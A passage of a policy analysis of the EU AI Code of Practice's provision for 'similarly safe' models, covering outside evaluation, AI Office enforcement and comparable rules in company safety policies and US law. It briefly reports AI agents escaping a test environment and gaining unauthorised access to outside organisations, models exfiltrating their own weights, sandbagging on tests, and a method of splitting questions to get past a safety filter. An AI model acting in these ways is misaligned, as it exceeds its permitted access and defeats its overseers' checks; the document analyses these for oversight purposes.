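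Outside evaluations are often shorter than the Code suggests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' practices with the Code and found that the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. If each outside round takes one week, the developer saves 40 team-days instead of 160.

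The cost is modest for a large company. If a team has four people who each cost €1,000 a day (both figures are invented), 160 team-days cost €640,000, plus computing power. This estimate supports *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), which calls the cost of outside assessment "minimal" for companies that spend millions or billions on training but gives no figure.

The provider's own staff also save time. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluations require people to negotiate terms, set up secure access and oversee the work. A leak is also less likely when fewer outsiders have access to an unprotected version of the model.

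However, the relief may not bring a release forward by much. The 20-day guideline also applies to internal teams, and outside evaluators can work at the same time as them. A provider saves four weeks only if the outside evaluation would have started after its own had finished. It is more likely to avoid delays in finding outside evaluators and agreeing terms with them.

### Should outside evaluators check the smaller models?

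Independent evaluators would be well placed to notice a mistake in the comparison, but the provider no longer has to use them once it has decided that its model qualifies for the relief. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders bring different expertise and methods, which can expose blind spots in a company's own tests and reveal dangerous capabilities the company has missed.

Soder and Oueslati wrote in March 2025, before the final Code, that whoever tests a general-purpose model has great freedom in choosing the method, so a company testing its own model can bias the outcome. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They also noted that small European companies have little power to demand assurances from the large companies whose models they use. This matters especially for smaller models, whose low prices attract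 such customers.

cep's *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* makes a different complaint. In it, Küsters warns that restrictions on external audits favour dominant companies, which can more easily carry out audits internally. Large companies do have an advantage under the final Code, but mainly because they own most of the usable baselines. A small company that does qualify gains more from the relief in proportion to its size, because outside evaluation takes up more of its budget.

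The main argument for the relief is that evaluators are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the small number of qualified assessors may limit how far the Code's outside-evaluation duty can be met. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the industry submission mentioned earlier, the objection was that compulsory outside assessment would use up limited risk-management resources. (The submission came from Microsoft, according to the German lobby register's entry for Microsoft's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).)

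The Code already excuses a provider that searches for evaluators and finds none, but a further exemption is needed to keep evaluators available for the models that need them most. Suppose three developers each release one frontier model and two smaller siblings in the same month, and all the qualified evaluators together can manage 12 rounds of testing, each covering one model and one risk. Testing all nine models for four risks would take 36 rounds. If the first developer to book uses all 12 rounds on its own models, its rivals will find no evaluators, and the Code will let them release their frontier models without outside tests. If the smaller siblings are exempt, 12 rounds are exactly enough to test the three frontier models for all four risks.

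This is a good reason to exempt smaller models from a full outside evaluation, but not to exclude outsiders entirely. Charnock and colleagues describe a basic level of access at which evaluators can query a model and see its answers but get little information about how it works. They suggest this level might suit minor updates and models with low systemic risk.

This kind of check would suit a similarly safe model well. Evaluators could rerun the lightweight benchmarks on both models, try any new tools and see whether the safeguards match. If this took five days per risk, the eight rounds for the two smaller models would need 40 team-days instead of 160. The check would catch a missing filter or a tolerance that is too generous. It would be much less likely to reveal a hidden ability, since Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious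 vulnerabilities.

The argument from scarcity also depends on outsiders having tested the baseline, which they may not have done. The exception for older baselines requires no such tests, and the provider of a newer baseline may have found no evaluators. The provider could then release a whole family of models without any independent test. The drafters could have prevented this by limiting relief from the evaluator duties to models compared with a baseline that outsiders had tested for the same risk.

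Exempting providers from publishing summaries is harder to justify than exempting them from outside evaluation. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Papadatos welcomes the summaries because they let the public and other experts examine companies' safety practices. A summary takes none of the evaluators' time, and it takes the provider little work because the full report already exists. If no outsider has tested a model, a published account of how it was compared with the accepted model would at least let other researchers check the comparison for mistakes.

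## How the status is claimed, checked and lost

A Signatory decides for itself whether its new model is similarly safe or safer, without needing the AI Office's approval. The company puts its reasons in the Model Report, sends the report to the AI Office by the day of release and can start selling the model at once. Outside evaluators may never test such a model and the public may never see a summary, so the AI Office is often the only body outside the company that could find a mistake in the comparison.

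### What the provider has to justify

Measure 7.3 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the provider to justify its claims that the baseline meets the conditions for a safe reference model and that the new model passes the comparison with it. Under Measure 7.4, a provider that used no outside evaluators must also explain why. The only two permitted reasons are that the model is similarly safe or that a proper search found nobody qualified, so the AI Office can tell which exception the provider is using.

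In the report, the provider must also include all test results that help to explain the model's risks, describe how it drew out the model's abilities, and attach at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These examples can reveal a bad comparison. For instance, if the new model scored low on biology because it refused to answer, some of them may be refusals. If the model refused 20 percent of the questions, the chance that five examples include a refusal is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. If it refused 5 percent, the chance is only 23 percent. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and 60 would raise that chance to 95 percent.

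An assessed baseline has its own report with the same kind of evidence, but a baseline from before July 2025 may have no such report. A provider that relies on such a baseline should therefore attach its raw results too, so that the AI Office can check both sides of the comparison. The Code does not expressly require this.

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. For a similarly safe model, one such condition is that the baseline model turns out to be dangerous. A provider that lists this condition must update its report if it occurs, and would find it hard to dismiss the finding as being about a different model.

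The Code lets each company choose who approves the comparison. A company can satisfy the Code's governance rules by having an executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor risk assessments without also running research or products. That executive would be a good choice to approve the comparison, because the product team benefits if the model qualifies.

### Release without approval

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The Code doesn't require a sworn statement, whereas a Californian developer would have had to certify its exemption under penalty of perjury.

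A provider may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, but it does not have to contain the justification under Measure 7.3. The AI Office could therefore receive the details of the comparison three weeks after the model's public release.

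Requiring advance approval would let the AI Office catch mistakes before they mattered, but would also delay many harmless models while a small staff worked through the reports. A short notice before release would be a reasonable compromise. Signatories must already finalize their general safety policy at least two weeks before releasing a model, and they could easily name the baseline and the risks for which they expect to claim the status then.

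### What the AI Office can do about a doubtful claim

The AI Office has had the power to act on a doubtful claim since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, beginning with requests for information. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a piece for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, mentions the relevant articles of the AI Act, including the one on fines.

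| Article | Power | Possible use against a doubtful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for complete test results, the benchmarks the provider rejected and its reasons for the tolerance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and obtain access to it | Rerun the benchmarks and compare the safeguards |
| 93 | Require corrective measures | Require stronger safeguards, or have the model restricted or withdrawn |
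| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise a breach of the Act or a misleading answer |

The Code helps with the first of these, because Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and explain them to the AI Office on request. A test by the AI Office would be stronger evidence, but the Office would need the baseline as well as the new model. If the provider has deleted the baseline, nobody can repeat the comparison.

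A mistaken claim does not automatically lead to a fine, because fines are for breaches of the Act and the reference-model provision is in the voluntary Code. A Signatory whose model never qualified cannot rely on the Code for the duties it skipped, so it would have to show that it met Article 55 in some other way. The risk is more obvious if the Signatory gives the AI Office incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, which Lawfare notes can itself lead to a fine.

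WSGR reports a maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The developer in the earlier example saved about €640,000 on outside testing. If it expected the maximum fine, a one in 940 chance of paying it would cancel out the saving. If it expected a fine of €5 million, the chance would have to be about 13 percent. A first fine over a disputed benchmark would probably be far below the maximum, so the deterrent depends mostly on how often the AI Office checks.

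The Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not postpone these powers. 高 reports that its main changes were later dates for high-risk AI systems and new bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. The criteria for similarly safe models are in the Code, so amending the Act would not in itself change them.

### The first months of enforcement

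The AI Office began by using Article 91. It titled its first formal letters, in August 2026, "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleadingly modest. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 providers had received requests (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency.

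Two incidents that summer made the safety requests more urgent. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

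The questions about external evaluation are the most relevant to the reference-model provision. If the AI Office asks why a model had no outside test, a provider relying on the provision has to say so and defend its comparison with the reference model. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. That dispute should matter less for a smaller model that a company has released in the EU, because the Act plainly covers such a model if it is a systemic-risk model.

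On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. A recall seems much more likely over a model that gives real help with a weapon, whether or not its provider had compared it with another model, than over a benchmark tolerance.

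Checking routine claims takes staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people in August, or about one for each provider that received a request. According to the European Commission, it can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Even so, the AI Office will probably be able to examine only a few comparisons closely. It would do well to start with those that rely on an old, unassessed baseline or a very small gap in scores.

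Insiders may help the AI Office choose which claims to check. The office now has a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for the whistleblower channel in July 2025. An employee could use it to report that a team tried several tolerances before its model passed, which an outsider would have almost no way to find out. The need for such channels became clear after the Hugging Face incident, when Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

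### When the baseline stops qualifying

A safe reference model can lose its status after a provider has relied on it to release a new model. The last paragraph of Appendix 2.2 then gives the provider six months either to find another safe reference model with which the new model passes the comparison, or to meet all the duties it had skipped for that model and complete the missing parts of the assessment. METR's sample policy has the same two options and deadline.

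The Code does not state exactly when the six months begin. A baseline fails once there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, so the period could start when credible evidence appears. Counting from the end of the provider's own investigation, as a provider might prefer, would let a slow investigation extend the deadline. For updates to a Model Report, the Code counts from when the provider becomes aware of the problem, and that seems the fairest starting point here too.

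The six-month grace period applies only if the baseline loses its status. It gives no extra time for changes to the new model, which the provider must still assess before release. It also does not cover a claim that was wrong from the start, such as one made by a provider that ignored published evidence against its baseline. If nobody had reason to suspect the problem at the time, the claim was valid, because the condition depends on what there were grounds to believe.

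Appendix 2.2 does not require the provider to tell the AI Office that a baseline has failed. The provider must update the new model's report if the case for accepting that model's risks has weakened materially, as it usually will when a baseline fails. But a provider that thinks its own tests still support the new model might conclude that it doesn't have to update the report, and the AI Office might then hear nothing for six months.

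### A filter that stops working

Suppose a provider's large model contains enough information to help someone make a pathogen, but a filter blocks dangerous questions. The following dates and events are invented.

- **1 March 2027.** The provider releases the large model after a full risk assessment. It has accepted the biological risk because of the filter.
- **3 May.** It releases a smaller model with the same filter and claims that it is similarly safe for biological risk. No outside evaluators test it.
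- **14 June.** University researchers publish a method of splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. It gets past the large model's filter in 70 percent of attempts.
- **18 June.** The provider confirms that the method works on both models.

The smaller model is still no riskier than the large one. But there is no longer good reason to think the large model's risk is acceptable, so the comparison no longer supports releasing the smaller one. If the six months run from 18 June, the provider has until 18 December.

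The simplest solution is to repair the filter. The repaired large model counts as a separate version for comparisons, so it can become the new baseline once the provider has assessed it and updated its report. The provider can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still hold. It must also install the repaired filter on the smaller model to keep the comparison valid.

The provider could instead look for an older baseline that is too weak in biology to need a filter. But the smaller model would probably score higher than that baseline and so fail the comparison.

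If neither works, the provider has to complete the outside evaluation it skipped. This could take about eight weeks, until mid-August, if the public call and the testing take 20 business days each, so six months is generous for one model and one risk. The provider would also have to give evaluators free access to the model and publish a summary where the Code requires one.

The six-month deadline is tighter if the fault affects several models. Suppose the provider used weak elicitation in all its tests of the large model and relied on the results for all four risks in two smaller models. The skipped work then amounts to eight rounds of outside testing, or 160 business days. One team would need 32 weeks and miss the deadline, while two teams could finish in 16. The exception for providers that find no evaluators also applies at this stage, so such a provider could meet the deadline without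 outside testing of either model.

A chain of comparisons could lengthen the delay. If a model that qualified by comparison can itself be a baseline, it might keep that status until its own six months ran out, and the next model in the chain would then get another six months. This is another reason to prefer the strict reading of Appendix 2.1, which rules out such chains.

### What protects the public during the six months

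The grace period gives the provider time to complete the skipped work, but the provider may not keep selling a dangerous model in the meantime. Under Measure 4.2, a provider may keep a model on the market only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and this duty has no grace period. By 18 June, the provider in the example knows that people can get dangerous help from both models. It must act without waiting for December, for instance by restricting the models to vetted customers, withdrawing them or strengthening the filter, and must then assess the risks again.

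The provider must also update both Model Reports. The Code's examples of reasons for an update include serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model", and its glossary counts safe reference models as similar. A near miss with the safe reference model is therefore a reason to update the smaller model's report too. If the method leads to serious harm, the incident-reporting deadlines also apply. After its first report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

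These duties are clear enough when the evidence is clear. But suppose the researchers' method works in only 5 percent of attempts, and biologists disagree about whether the answers would help anyone. There may be reasonable grounds to doubt the baseline, but the provider has not yet concluded that either model's risk is unacceptable. The Code calls for the provider to finish its update "within a reasonable amount of time", but sets no fixed limit and does not expressly require any restrictions during the investigation. The low success rate is little reassurance, because someone who can make 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of getting at least one answer.

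Monitoring can shorten this period of doubt by showing whether people are using the method. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with Signatories in July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing the use of released models can support risk assessments. The AI Office can also use its own powers if it learns of the problem. It would be better still if the Code restored outside evaluators' free access as soon as a baseline came into doubt. The provider could arrange this access far sooner than a full evaluation, and the evaluators might find out within days whether the smaller model has the same weakness.

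### The record of use since August 2025

Little is publicly known about how often Signatories have used the provision. There is no well-known example of a company openly claiming the status for a model, but claims may have gone unnoticed in companies' safety policies or system cards (the documents they publish about a model's tests and safeguards), or may appear only in reports to the AI Office.

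To claim the status explicitly, a company would name the baseline model and the systemic risk, and rely on the criteria in Appendix 2. Companies also compare new models with old ones for other reasons, such as to advertise an improvement or to explain why a model remains below a threshold in their own policy. A company that says its new model is worse at hacking than its predecessor has therefore not necessarily used the provision, and may still have hired outside evaluators and published a full summary.

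The most detailed public application of the concept is still a template, METR's sample policy. Its November 2025 revision keeps the concept and uses it to limit evaluators' access and six-monthly reassessments. METR states that it does not believe the policy reduces risks to acceptable levels. The August version allowed a company to reduce "post-market monitoring" in general for a qualifying risk. A company that copied that version would have gone further than the Code allows, because the Code removes only the duty to give evaluators free access.

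A November 2025 indicator from the Future of Life Institute compares eight developers' outside testing with the Code's requirements. The four that had signed the safety chapter (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) all reported some outside testing. OpenAI named nine testers for GPT-5, including government institutes in the United States and Britain. Google and xAI did not name theirs.

The indicator is weak evidence about whether companies use the provision, because it mainly covers flagship models, for which they have the least reason to claim the status. One of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was already on the EU market when the Code came out. Gaps in the table are also ambiguous. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists two outside testers, both for misalignment, and none for biological risk. Anthropic might have claimed the status for biology, but it might equally have failed to find evaluators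 or used some that the indicator does not list. A similar table for the smaller models in each family would be more informative.

Signing the Code does not show that a company makes careful comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing. It gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral, which have also signed the safety chapter. These grades cover much more than comparisons between models, but they are a reason for the AI Office to check some companies' claims more closely than others'.

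Some providers may not need the provision. Commission guidelines that METR quotes treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that improves a model through further training can therefore update the existing report and reuse whatever still applies. The provision is more useful for a model with its own pre-training run.

The relief also makes its own use hard to detect, because outsiders can't tell whether a missing summary means that the provider claimed the status, judged publication unnecessary or broke the Code. Counting public claims will therefore probably understate how often providers claim the status, and the models left out are the ones that outsiders know least about.

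The AI Office could clarify matters through the taskforce of Signatories that it chairs, but the published account of the July 2026 meeting does not mention Appendix 2. Participants did discuss clauses that let a company advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. This suggests that it would also be wary of generous readings of the reference-model provision.

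The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the AI Office may issue guidance and will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The review could add a duty to publish a one-line notice for each claim, naming the new model, the baseline and the risks. The notice would reveal no trade secrets, and researchers could use it to decide which models to test first. But the duty would bind only companies that signed the updated Code, and a Signatory may withdraw at any time.

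## Other rules that relax duties by comparison

Under the EU Code, a provider can use a model as its baseline only if there is no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. Several other rules also lighten a developer's duties based on how its model compares with another. Most of these rules accept baselines that nobody has found safe, so they need a different justification.

### Models weaker than one that anyone can download

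Commitment 6 of the Code's safety chapter requires a Signatory to decide which attackers its security should withstand, including outsiders and its own staff, and to put suitable protections in place. The European Commission's text exempts a model from the whole Commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download.

The downloadable model can be from any company and any country, and it can be notoriously dangerous. The exemption presumably rests on the idea that a thief gains nothing by stealing a model when a better one is free. Write h(m, t) for the help that model m gives with a harmful task t. Stealing m then adds at most the largest value, over all harmful tasks t, of

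h(m, t) − h(open, t).

If the open model is at least as good at every harmful task, this is never above zero, whether or not the open model is safe.

The Code sensibly limits the exemption to security. The same reasoning would be a much weaker reason to drop safeguards against misuse by customers. Someone who can steal and run a large model can also download and run one, but many chatbot users could do neither.

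The argument works only if the open model is at least as good at *every* harmful task, but the Code refers only to "capabilities". Suppose an open model scores 65 on biology, 50 on cyber and 60 on manipulation. The smaller sibling in the earlier example scored 55, 49 and 51, so it is weaker on all three. The coding specialist scored 50, 57 and 49. Its average is lower than the open model's, 52 against 58, but someone who stole it would still get a better hacking tool than the open model. Because the Code aims to reduce systemic risk, the specialist should not be exempt.

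An open model can also be stronger overall than a closed one but lack dangerous knowledge. METR's sample policy suggests removing hazardous chemical and biological material from training data, and cites research on doing so for open-weight models. If the developer of the best open model had done this, a weaker closed model trained on unfiltered data might be worth stealing just for its knowledge of biology.

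Commitment 6 also covers unauthorised access, not only theft. An intruder who secretly alters a model used by millions of people can reach all of them, which downloading a free model does not make possible. METR's policy lists further threats, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sets up a hidden deployment on the company's computers. The damage from these depends on what the model tends to do and what it can reach, so the existence of a better open model does not reduce it. The drafters should therefore have waived only the protections against theft. Article 55 of the AI Act still requires adequate cybersecurity, so a provider would be unwise to treat the exemption as permission to have none.

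Timing is also a problem, because a frontier model is weaker than the best open models early in training and overtakes them later. Read literally, the Code requires no security until then, but an intruder who got into the network earlier could wait and take the finished model. A prudent developer will secure the model from the start. The open-model baseline is more durable than a safe reference model, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

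METR's summary misstates the exemption so that almost no model would qualify. It applies the security duties to models with capabilities "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Nearly every model is at least as capable as some open-weight model, so a company that copied this sentence would commit itself to far more security than the Code requires.

### The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models

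The AI Act imposes its systemic-risk duties only on models with high-impact capabilities or an equivalent impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The baseline is therefore the most advanced models, however dangerous they may be.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. In the same notification, it can contest the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the provider must produce the evidence and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. In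 the example of three models, the smallest is at twice the threshold and the largest at twenty times, so the developer has a much better case for the smallest.

Good safeguards do not help the provider's case, as Technology's Legal Edge points out. The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), and reassessment is possible after six months. This procedure is stricter than the one in SB 1047's drafts, which let a developer exempt its own model before training it.

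The procedure is strict, but the comparison is a poor test of safety. If the best models of 2027 give serious help with biological weapons, a model slightly behind them may do so too. Its provider could still argue that it does not match the most advanced models. The Act avoids this contradiction only by defining systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

It is also unclear how to tell which models are the most advanced. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose comparing each model with one reference model, which the enforcement authority would choose. They use GPT-4o as their example. Testers would run benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming, and combine the scores s(m, b) into a weighted sum:

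S(m) = w₁s(m, 1) + w₂s(m, 2) + … + wₙs(m, n).

A model has high-impact capabilities if S(m), its weighted benchmark score, reaches a threshold based on the reference model. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most. In earlier research that the proposal cites, three such combinations explained 97 percent of the variation in capabilities, so a few numbers can summarise a model's general ability fairly well. To save work, a model that did badly on individual benchmarks would not need the remaining tests.

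A weighted sum lets a weakness in mathematics offset a strength in programming. That is acceptable for judging whether a model is advanced overall, but it would be a bad way to apply the Code's comparison, which concerns one risk at a time. Hobbhahn and colleagues also include measures against "sandbagging", or deliberately performing poorly on the tests. Companies normally want high scores, but under this method a low score would bring lighter duties.

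The proposal recommends updating the reference model, benchmarks and thresholds every six months. Without updates, any model as good as GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, would always count as one of the most advanced. But each time the authority raised the threshold, it would stop regulating some models that it had judged to need regulation six months earlier, even though they were no safer. That would be justified only if defences against misuse had improved or the earlier threshold had been too low.

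### The unchanged compute threshold

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted to confine the systemic-risk duties to frontier models. In their July 2025 statement, they urged the European Commission to update the compute threshold, create a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities. They also wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models.

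At least part of this had political support. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that month, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. In October, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a system of regular reviews.

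Progress since then has been slow. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, dated 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

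If the threshold were raised, the reference-model provision would apply to fewer models. At 10^26, both of the smaller models in the example would normally fall outside the systemic-risk rules, so their developer would have no reason to compare them with a reference model and no duty to find out whether either was unusually dangerous. A quick procedure for contesting the presumption seems better, because the provider would have to produce evidence about the actual model, but the AI Office would need staff to examine that evidence.

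Companies that modify someone else's model benefit from a rule that compares only computing power. According to the European Commission's FAQ, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. A company modifying the largest model in the example could use almost 6.7 × 10^25 operations without becoming a provider, which is more than was used to train the middle model. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure danger, and a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

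### When a company tests its own models again

AI companies also use comparisons in their voluntary safety policies, mainly to decide when a new model needs a full assessment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has the clearest numerical rule. The company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed comprehensively. Either of two things was enough:

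- the model was at least four times ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields; or
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, although the executive responsible for the policy could order a full assessment.

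This relief went much further than the EU Code's, under which a provider still tests every model internally. The tolerance was also far wider, since a model could be almost four times ahead of its baseline and still skip the assessment. That is defensible only if the baseline was a long way from being dangerous. Anthropic's original policy of 2023 addressed this with a sixfold buffer. If c is a model's effective compute and H is the level at which a dangerous capability appears, then

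c(new) < 4c(reference) and c(reference) ≤ H/6

together imply that c(new) is less than two-thirds of H. The new model is then safe even though it is more capable than the baseline.

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from the danger level. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for precise buffers, and acknowledges that its tests in one field had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. But without a figure for the buffer, it is hard to know whether a fourfold increase is small enough.

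Anthropic also lengthened the time trigger from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. It had missed one deadline by three days. It used calendar time because it had no good measure of how much fine-tuning had improved a model. But six months can bring much more improvement in one year than in another.

Anthropic chose its baseline better. It compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, even if it had released others since. Suppose four models follow a fully assessed one, each 1.5 times ahead of the one before. The third is 3.4 times ahead of the assessed model, and the fourth is 5.1 times ahead, which passes the fourfold trigger for a full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model with its predecessor, none of the four would have reached the trigger.

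Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has no numerical trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly released models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of a new public model only if that model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed publicly. A similar rule, with a 30-day deadline, applies to models it uses only internally, but the test is whether certain risks are significantly greater.

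Anthropic can therefore wait until the next report to publish its analysis of a model that is not significantly more capable. The comparison used to determine whether Anthropic carried out a full assessment, but now it affects when the analysis is published. This relaxes the company's duties less and is safer, but "significantly" leaves it more discretion than the earlier factor of four did. The rule for public models could also miss a specialized model that is much better at biology without being more capable overall.

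Anthropic has also used a named model as a baseline. According to its version history, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it promised sabotage risk reports for all later frontier models "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy required one. Outsiders can check a named baseline more easily than a general reference to earlier models.

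Anthropic's current policy also lets the company justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add little to the risks that other companies' systems already create. If it does so and industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

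This resembles the argument for the open-weight exemption, but the reasoning is weaker when applied to releasing a model. If a better model is already free to download, the theft of a weaker one may add no risk. Releasing a second dangerous model can still add risk, because it can reach new users and fail in new ways. Two companies could also each cite the other's model to justify their own, leaving neither with a reason to stop.

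OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also compared new models with earlier ones, but without Anthropic's fourfold rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models mainly when their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a risk assessment for a frontier model's first release, and another for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Under the framework's first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In both 2025 documents, as in Anthropic's current policy, the company decides what counts as a large enough improvement. Later editions of either document may differ.

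### American laws and proposals since SB 1047

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, does not lighten duties for models that are no riskier than an already accepted one. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model above this threshold or a substantially modified version of an old one, even if the model is weaker than others already in use. Most of the law's duties concern transparency and cost much less than SB 1047's would have, so developers have less to gain from an exemption.

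New York's RAISE Act has no such provision either. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, which was later amended, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing power cost more than $5 million. The EU's third draft, by contrast, treated distillation as a possible way to qualify for lighter duties.

It is uncertain whether any of the 2026 federal bills contains relief of this kind. The best-known industry proposals concern other matters. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). If Congress required outside evaluation, it would face the same shortage of evaluators as the EU, and comparing new models with an already accepted one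 would be an obvious way to save evaluators' time.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Baseline | Must the baseline be safe? | Test | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 drafts, June 2024 text | An exempt model, or one outside the bill that manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities | Yes | Equal or lesser general capability | Most of the bill's duties |
| EU Code, similarly safe or safer models | A safe reference model | Yes, though older models need no assessment under the Code | No materially different scenarios, no higher benchmark scores, no known difference that raises the risk | Outside evaluation and access, some updates and publication |
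| EU Code, Commitment 6 | Any model with downloadable parameters | No | Inferior capabilities | All the Code's security duties |
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | The most advanced models | No | Capabilities below theirs, as the Commission decides | All systemic-risk duties |
| EU rule on modified models | The original model | No | Modification uses no more than one-third of the original's training compute | The modifier does not become a provider |
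| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Its last comprehensively assessed model | Yes, with its safeguards | Less than four times ahead in effective compute, and less than six months of improvements | Further testing |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (public models) | All models whose main risks it has analysed publicly | No, but it must have analysed their risks | Not significantly more capable | A separate analysis before the next Risk Report |
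| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Earlier models and existing safeguards reports | Existing safeguards must cover the risks | No unexpected, significant increase in capability | A new assessment of an update or distilled model |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | The earlier version of the same model | The company must have assessed it | No meaningful new capabilities or material gain in performance | A further risk assessment |
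| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | – | – | None |

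## When a model that tests no worse is still more dangerous

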